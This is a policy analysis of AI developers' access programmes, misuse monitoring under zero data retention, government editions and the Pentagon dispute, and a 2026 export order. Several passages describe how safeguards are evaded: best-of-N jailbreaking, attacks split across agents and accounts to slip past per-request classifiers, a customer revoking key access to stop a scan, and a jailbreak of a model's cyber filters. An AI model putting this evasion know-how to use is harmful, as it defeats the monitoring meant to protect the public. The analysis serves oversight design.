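Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now a firm can fall behind because an AI company approved its rival first. The developers also sell their own security products, so they have a commercial interest in a market whose entry rules they help set.

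Independent researchers have the clearest complaint, because they can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, whatever their record. A testing firm may support its application to Anthropic with one recent CVE credit, but a freelancer who found the same flaw can get Defense Access at most. Organisations do give developers more to check, since they have managed devices, background checks and someone to call about unusual account activity. Even so, a freelancer with ten years of public work may be less of a risk than a new employee at an approved company. A route based on a long public record, perhaps with a dedicated device and close monitoring, would admit some of these freelancers.

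Approval for the lower tiers can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), an application security site, said that Claude blocked his work one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon. This was one case from the programme's early weeks, but Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access suggests that it wants quick decisions to be routine.

Researchers outside the United States face obstacles that a better application can't remove. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In October Anthropic listed its reasons for turning organisations down, including the legal environment they operate in and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, because a government could order even a trustworthy company to break its promises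 to Anthropic. But they count against a defender because of where it works, whatever its record, and hospitals in those countries run much of the same vulnerable software.

The developers answer that access is already international and growing. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI accepts qualified applicants to Rosalind Biodefense worldwide. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. These examples show that foreign applicants can qualify, although a large public agency is much easier to vet than a four-person security firm in Nairobi.

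When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best suited to run such large security projects. That body could also vet researchers on behalf of all developers, using published criteria and giving applicants a right of appeal. For now, a researcher who needs both Claude and GPT models has to apply to each company separately, and OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain what caused it.

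## Business customers: data retention and the monitoring of misuse

Vetting gives a developer evidence about a customer at the time of approval. The developer has to monitor traffic to find out what the customer does afterwards, or whether a thief is using its account. This is harder under zero data retention, which many banks, hospitals and law firms want, because the developer has no record of past traffic to review.

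### Why records help

Under zero data retention, classifiers still check each request and can block it, but they can't compare it with what the same account sent last week.

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In a hypothetical case where a filter stops 99% of the variations and the attempts are independent, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer could catch an attack this crude without storing any text, just by counting how many requests it blocks from each account.

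Counting doesn't help if every request passes the filter. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A student might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

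AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it easier to split an attack into smaller tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation, documented by Anthropic in September, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that checks one of those tasks alone may detect only what looks like an ordinary login.

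Records can also protect the customer. Some misuse involves stolen company credentials, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and the developer can detect it only by noticing abnormal behaviour. That requires a record of the account's normal use.

Any storage period can miss a slow enough attack. If prompts are deleted after 30 days, the record of one step will be gone before an attacker who waits six weeks takes the next. Stored prompts are also a security risk, because thieves would want those from a bank or a hospital.

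### OpenAI's six arrangements

OpenAI has six arrangements for API customers. The table shows what each one keeps for monitoring misuse.

| Arrangement | What is stored | Where | Who can read it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default logs | Prompts, answers and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI, to enforce its policies and agreements |
| Modified abuse monitoring | No prompts or answers | Nowhere | Nobody; automated checks run on each request |
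| Zero data retention (ZDR) | No prompts or answers | Nowhere | Nobody; automated checks run on each request |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers | Storage the customer controls | Automated systems, which look for patterns across requests, and the customer's staff |
| Private retention | Encrypted prompts and answers | OpenAI | Automated systems; OpenAI staff only if the law requires it |
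| Safety retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | OpenAI | OpenAI staff, after a flag |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). Both handle monitoring logs the same way, but they differ in how they handle the data that some features rely on. Under modified abuse monitoring, customers can use every feature, and OpenAI may store that data, for example so that a program can retrieve an earlier answer. Under ZDR, how much data OpenAI keeps depends partly on which features a company uses. OpenAI does not store answers from the main text interfaces, but a document uploaded through the separate file interface stays there until someone deletes it or it expires.

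In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets it look for patterns across requests while the customer keeps the records (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). When the automated systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

OpenAI can impose private retention or safety retention on a customer. It can make a model ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for that customer by giving written notice. Under private retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. It uses safety retention only when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content, but the customer's other traffic stays under its previous terms.

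It is unclear who could decrypt data held under private retention. In August, OpenAI described an option in which it would store the content but only the customer would hold the encryption keys, so OpenAI's staff couldn't read it. Its current terms for private retention allow human review where the law requires it. Such a review would be possible only if the customer helped or OpenAI could decrypt the data itself, and the difference would matter to a law firm with privileged documents.

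OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit, and keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it. It does this even under ZDR, modified abuse monitoring and private retention. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

These arrangements let OpenAI tighten monitoring of one suspicious customer without changing the terms for the rest. But a company approved for zero data retention today can't be sure of having it on the next model.

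### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic initially set its data retention rule by model. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it designated both as "Covered Models", meaning that their abilities create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. An attacker therefore couldn't avoid the rule by buying access through a different cloud.

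The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which could keep that arrangement for older models and turn on retention in a separate workspace for the new ones. Nothing changed for people using the Claude app, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could look at anything the automated systems flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them or its systems have flagged them. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

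Many customers still couldn't accept the data retention rule, even if they trusted Anthropic. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Some industries also have strict rules about who may see material such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

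In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. About a week later, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

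On 1 September Anthropic announced a different arrangement for businesses. It had strong commercial reasons, since it earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, so retention now depends on the type of customer as well as the model.

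### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Those systems scan a rolling window of traffic for leaked credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities.

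When the scan finds a worrying pattern, it produces a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so an analyst investigating it presumably has to find the conversation in the customer's own storage. Customers can feed these cases into the software they already use to track security alerts.

Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group made up of the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Customers can choose separately whether to own the storage, hold the keys and have review fully automated. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, though the cloud provider bills for storage. Customers lose some features. Under the zero-retention version of EFS, for instance, they can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's managed service.

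EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. For nearly three months, some businesses could use these models without the retention that Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, which is plausible for a regulated bank. But Anthropic had itself warned about stolen credentials, and thieves can steal them from well-run companies too.

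### Who learns of a flag, and who can act

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses the model to plan attacks over several days. If the bank uses Private Safety Processing or the zero-retention form of EFS, the scan may detect the pattern and alert the bank, which has good reason to cancel the key. OpenAI also receives a limited signal and can act on the account even if the bank is slow to respond.

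With EFS, the response to a flag depends more on the customer. Nobody at Anthropic reads the flag, and the customer's security team has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank probably has people watching such a queue day and night, but at a small law firm an alert on Friday evening might wait until Monday.

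Suppose the scan flags an employee who is testing the bank's own network with permission. The bank can check the conversation, ask the employee's manager and dismiss the alert. OpenAI knows only the type of activity and its severity, so it might restrict an honest customer. The bank could appeal by sharing the relevant conversations. EFS avoids this problem by leaving the decision to people who can read the evidence.

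The designs differ most when the customer is the one misusing the model, for instance a company that criminals set up to get access. Under EFS, the alert would go to the criminals and might help them work out which behaviour to avoid. OpenAI's design has the same weakness, because customers receive the full alert, but OpenAI at least learns that something is wrong. It can't read the conversations without the customer's cooperation, which criminals won't give. It could still suspend the account based on the signal, or move the customer to safety retention and have its staff read whatever the classifiers flag next.

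Anthropic doesn't address dishonest customers in its September announcement. Its classifiers would still check each request, and the company can refuse EFS to organisations it doesn't trust. In its API documentation, Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged content even under zero-retention arrangements. If this applies to EFS, Anthropic has a way to investigate a criminal customer. But it says it keeps no copy of EFS data after transferring it to the customer's storage, and it should explain how it reconciles the two statements.

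A dishonest customer might also try to stop the scan by removing Anthropic's access to the stored data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that customers who hold the key to their data can do this. Anthropic could respond by refusing to serve the model whenever the scan can't run. Its API already rejects requests for Fable 5 from organisations without the required retention settings, so a similar check seems feasible.

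Attacks that span several customers are also hard to piece together. If a group spreads its work over accounts at five companies, each company's records contain only part of the attack. A developer that held all the records could compare them, as Anthropic could for direct customers under the June rule, but this is harder when each customer holds its own records under its own keys. OpenAI could still notice similar signals from several customers at about the same time, though it would have little else to connect those signals.

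Before Anthropic announced EFS, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, compared its position with OpenAI's in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. EFS goes further than OpenAI's approach because it lets the customer hold both.

### What the companies have demonstrated

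Both systems were available to some customers by late November 2026. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper. Its documentation now lists the system as an option and refers customers to the paper and a setup guide.

Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta on 23 November, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change the same day. EFS covers Anthropic's own platform and the versions of Claude sold through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. The quality of monitoring may therefore depend partly on which cloud a customer uses.

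This is good evidence that customers can store the records themselves, but it doesn't show how well the scans detect misuse. Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic has described EFS as "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use", but without those figures readers can't compare it with the 30-day rule it partly replaced.

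The endorsements in Anthropic's announcement don't fill this gap. Most of the executives praised the control they would have over their data, which they are well placed to judge. But they spoke before the rollout, and even an experienced customer can't easily tell how many attacks a scan has missed.

The privacy claims also need outside checks. Gogia considers this kind of system entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it. Even if a white paper describes a sound design, customers need to know that the software on the servers matches it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discusses technical ways to provide this assurance, including confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is processing it, and remote attestation, which lets a customer check cryptographically what software a distant machine is running. Tetali, who leads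 OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, calls the field an open area and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining problems. Updates are a problem because customers have to check each new version of the scanner.

Detection should be easier to test than privacy. Either company could have outside testers stage the same attack, spread over several weeks and accounts, under each of its retention arrangements. It could then publish how often its monitoring caught the attack, how long detection took, and how many innocent customers were flagged.

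## Government editions: contracts, hosting and changed behaviour

A developer can suspend a bank that misuses its model, but it has less control over a defence ministry, which may run the model on a network the developer can't see.

Companies use "government edition" to describe the ordinary product on approved servers, the ordinary model under a looser contract, or a model that behaves differently. Approved servers protect the agency's data but don't change what the model will do. A looser contract changes what officials are allowed to ask for, and a model that behaves differently may also refuse fewer requests.

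### The same product on approved servers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 so that US agencies could run ChatGPT in their own Microsoft Azure cloud, including the part of Azure reserved for government. It had much the same features as ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. In June 2025 OpenAI brought ChatGPT Gov into a broader programme, OpenAI for Government.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is an edition for federal, state and local bodies that runs in the secure cloud of Palantir, a data company. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, this edition is approved at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. It has no web or mobile version, and new models usually arrive shortly after their commercial release. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's government cloud, which the Pentagon has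 approved for more sensitive data.

FedRAMP approval applies to the cloud service rather than the model, so it shows that an agency's files are reasonably safe from intruders but not whether the model will help an official do something harmful. Amazon has each Claude model authorised separately for its government cloud, so an agency using that cloud may have to wait for a newer model and any improvement in how it was trained to refuse requests.

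### The same model under a looser contract

A clause in Anthropic's usage policy lets the company tailor use restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately reduce the harms the policy addresses. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to get an outside review or publish the agreed terms.

In 2024 Anthropic announced the first exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or warn of possible military action. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. It limited the exceptions to models that did not require stronger protections under its safety policy at the time.

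Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon later became much looser. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

This is a strong form of tailoring by contract. An intelligence agency has lawful reasons to do things that Anthropic would ban a private customer for attempting. But the developer both negotiates the sale and judges whether the remaining restrictions are adequate, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they are.

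### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a set of custom models that Anthropic built for US national security customers. They refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, and they handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages that matter to security agencies better. Anthropic says it put them through the same safety testing as its other models. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through Anthropic's partners.

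An ordinary model may refuse to work with a document that has classification markings because, for most users, having one suggests a leak. An analyst with a clearance handles such documents every day, so the refusal protects nobody. Anthropic describes Claude Gov as custom-built, which suggests that its weights differ from those of the public models and need their own safety tests, although a system prompt might have been enough to prevent these refusals.

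The filters around the model also differ. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

An agency that studies dangerous diseases will naturally ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else, so a model's ordinary safeguards can obstruct its work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

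### The Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

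The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency could assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from records it may lawfully obtain one at a time. A developer is well placed to make the technical judgment about its own model's reliability, but it has less claim to decide the surveillance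 question, which is largely about what the law should forbid.

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). He also told the department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, reads this second instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. By March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a similar clause for their contracts.

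Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

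Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company under two laws, which is why two courts later reached different results.

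Even so, the relationship between Anthropic and the government never ended completely. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei to say he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the government later helped the company develop its process for vetting biologists.

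### Should a supplier have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military operations. The argument has force because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the institute, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

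Two episodes made the concern more concrete for the Pentagon. Michael recalled that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. A commander can't sensibly wait for a supplier to respond, though Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

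The evidence for an actual veto is weaker. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company didn't object to Claude's use in the operation. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The argument against a veto therefore supports choosing a different supplier, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may do so. It is a weaker argument for excluding Anthropic from other companies' defence contracts, though the Pentagon has a reasonable interest in whether a subcontractor's software will work when needed.

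### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached its own deal to supply models for classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal contained the same two limits that Anthropic had wanted. But OpenAI had also agreed to allow any lawful use, and it was unclear to Kahn (2026) how both could be true (*OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract language lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, then lists limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

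OpenAI relies on technical and practical controls to enforce these limits:

- **Cloud-only deployment.** The models run on servers and not on devices in the field, such as drones. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself.
- **Its own safety systems.** OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers and keeps full discretion over them. It says it doesn't supply models without safety training.
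- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

OpenAI could also terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms.

After public criticism, OpenAI announced additional terms on 2 March that bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from commercial sources. Agencies can buy location records and similar data without the process they would need to collect them directly. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

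OpenAI accepted weaker contract terms than Anthropic had wanted, but says it can enforce them with classifiers. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the Pentagon's systems. If the classifiers work as described and the Pentagon leaves them alone, OpenAI's arrangement could prevent more misuse than Anthropic's did.

### What critics find missing

Tillipman doubts that the contract gives OpenAI much independent protection. Anthropic wanted outright bans that it could enforce as the supplier, whereas OpenAI's limits depend on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets first, and often alone. If the Pentagon decides that a new kind of data analysis doesn't count as surveillance, OpenAI has little ground to object under the contract.

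OpenAI answers that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen the limits. But in the published passages, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that identifies a particular version of a policy. Other references, such as "applicable DoD directives", have no such date. The full contract might settle this, but OpenAI has released only extracts.

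The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign group's contacts, and the result includes profiles of 200 Americans. The analyst didn't set out to monitor them, so the Pentagon could treat the profiles as incidental. Tillipman suggests that defining surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or setting a procedure for handling them, would close the gap.

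She also asks which term prevails if OpenAI's classifiers block a lawful request. The Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety systems. Altman told staff that the government might put up with those systems, even if they were annoying, because OpenAI had the best models. If so, the protection depends partly on OpenAI staying ahead of competitors that raise fewer objections. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and Altman expected at least one rival, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. The Pentagon already had agreements with Google and xAI, each with the same maximum value as Anthropic's.

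Ending the contract is a weak remedy because it comes after the misuse. It may also not be possible during a war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

The cloud-only rule is also limited because a model can influence who is killed without being on board a weapon. The same newspaper reported that Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. People may still approve each strike, but their approval may add little if they have only seconds to review a long list.

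### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the laws behind the two designations have different routes of appeal. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against it. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a blog that covers AI disputes, describes the September ruling in detail.

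| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
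| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Acceptable because of urgency, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. She reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on its terms isn't an adversary secretly corrupting a system. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

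Lin also struck down Hegseth's order barring all business with Anthropic, an order the government no longer defended, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. She left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied the broader 2018 law. They accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motive was irrelevant, because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product. They gave little weight to the lack of a remote off switch, since Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the military can't use an old one forever. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

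Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should have a meaning close to that of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and so requires deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

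The two courts' readings of "supply chain risk" can both be right, because the laws define the term differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. The government's best point is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. However, Michael wrote in his memorandum justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That is strong evidence that the company's public statements contributed to the decision.

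The majority's reading could also affect safeguards more widely, because every trained refusal denies a user some function. If a refusal can count as manipulation whatever its purpose, a developer risks exclusion for openly keeping extra limits in a military edition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

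On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

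The remaining designation bars direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. Defence contractors may use Claude for other work, and Anthropic still sells it to civilian agencies, states and cities.

### Who can check safeguards on a classified network?

Anthropic showed in court that it couldn't shut down or alter Claude on the Pentagon's systems, or read the prompts. This was its best defence, but it also meant that Anthropic couldn't have known whether officials were obeying its two bans. The table compares what the companies and the California court have described.

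| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon, early 2026 | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Standard | Fewer with classified material | Safety training kept |
| Live filters | Can detect and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores but can't block | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the developer can see | Depends on the retention arrangement | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Unclear; some staff have clearances |
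| Limits on use | General usage policy | Looser policy with two firm bans | Lawful use, with limits tied to law and policy |

The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before using it, giving it prompts that resembled real tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. Such tests can show whether a model is unreliable or has been tampered with, but not whether officials later use a reliable model to watch Americans. The Pentagon also has little incentive to look for its own breaches of a supplier's rules.

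OpenAI says its design lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. That would be a large improvement, but the company hasn't explained how much traffic its cleared staff can examine or what they may do if they find a violation. Secrecy rules could stop them from telling the public or even most of their colleagues. Even with full access, a classifier can check only the request, not the legal authority behind it. A request to summarise one person's messages may look the same whether or not a judge has approved the surveillance.

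Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the sale would be better placed to check. Congress could give the job to an inspector general, who audits a department from within, and require regular reports to its intelligence and armed services committees. The inspector could start with the kind of risk scores that Claude Gov already records, sampling the highest ones and asking what authority officials had for each use. These checks would happen after each use, so no commander would have to wait for a company's permission. The president can dismiss the inspector, so the reports to Congress would matter as much as the audits.

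## Access by nationality and location: the US export order of June 2026

A government can set terms for its own use of a model and also decide who else may use it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both versions for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

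### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both versions on Tuesday 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, found a way of prompting Fable that got past its cyber filters. Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

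Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The Decoder reports instead that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by 10 p.m.

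The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees living in the United States. Some of the staff who might have had to fix the model's filters therefore lost access to it. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

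The two sides blame each other for the outcome. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", IAPP reported. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says Anthropic didn't take the request seriously enough, while a source close to the company says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. These accounts are compatible on the main point, that officials wanted Fable withdrawn and Anthropic considered the finding too minor to justify withdrawal.

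### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, including writing the report's one piece of exploit code. Anthropic said one of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the order couldn't keep this ability from foreign attackers. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said the researchers had used a defensive technique.

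The government still had some reason to worry. By Anthropic's own classification, Fable's filters should stop requests to write exploits, and one such request had got through within days. That exploit was simple, but the same technique might also have worked on a harder one. The UK AI Security Institute had already developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, which is cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

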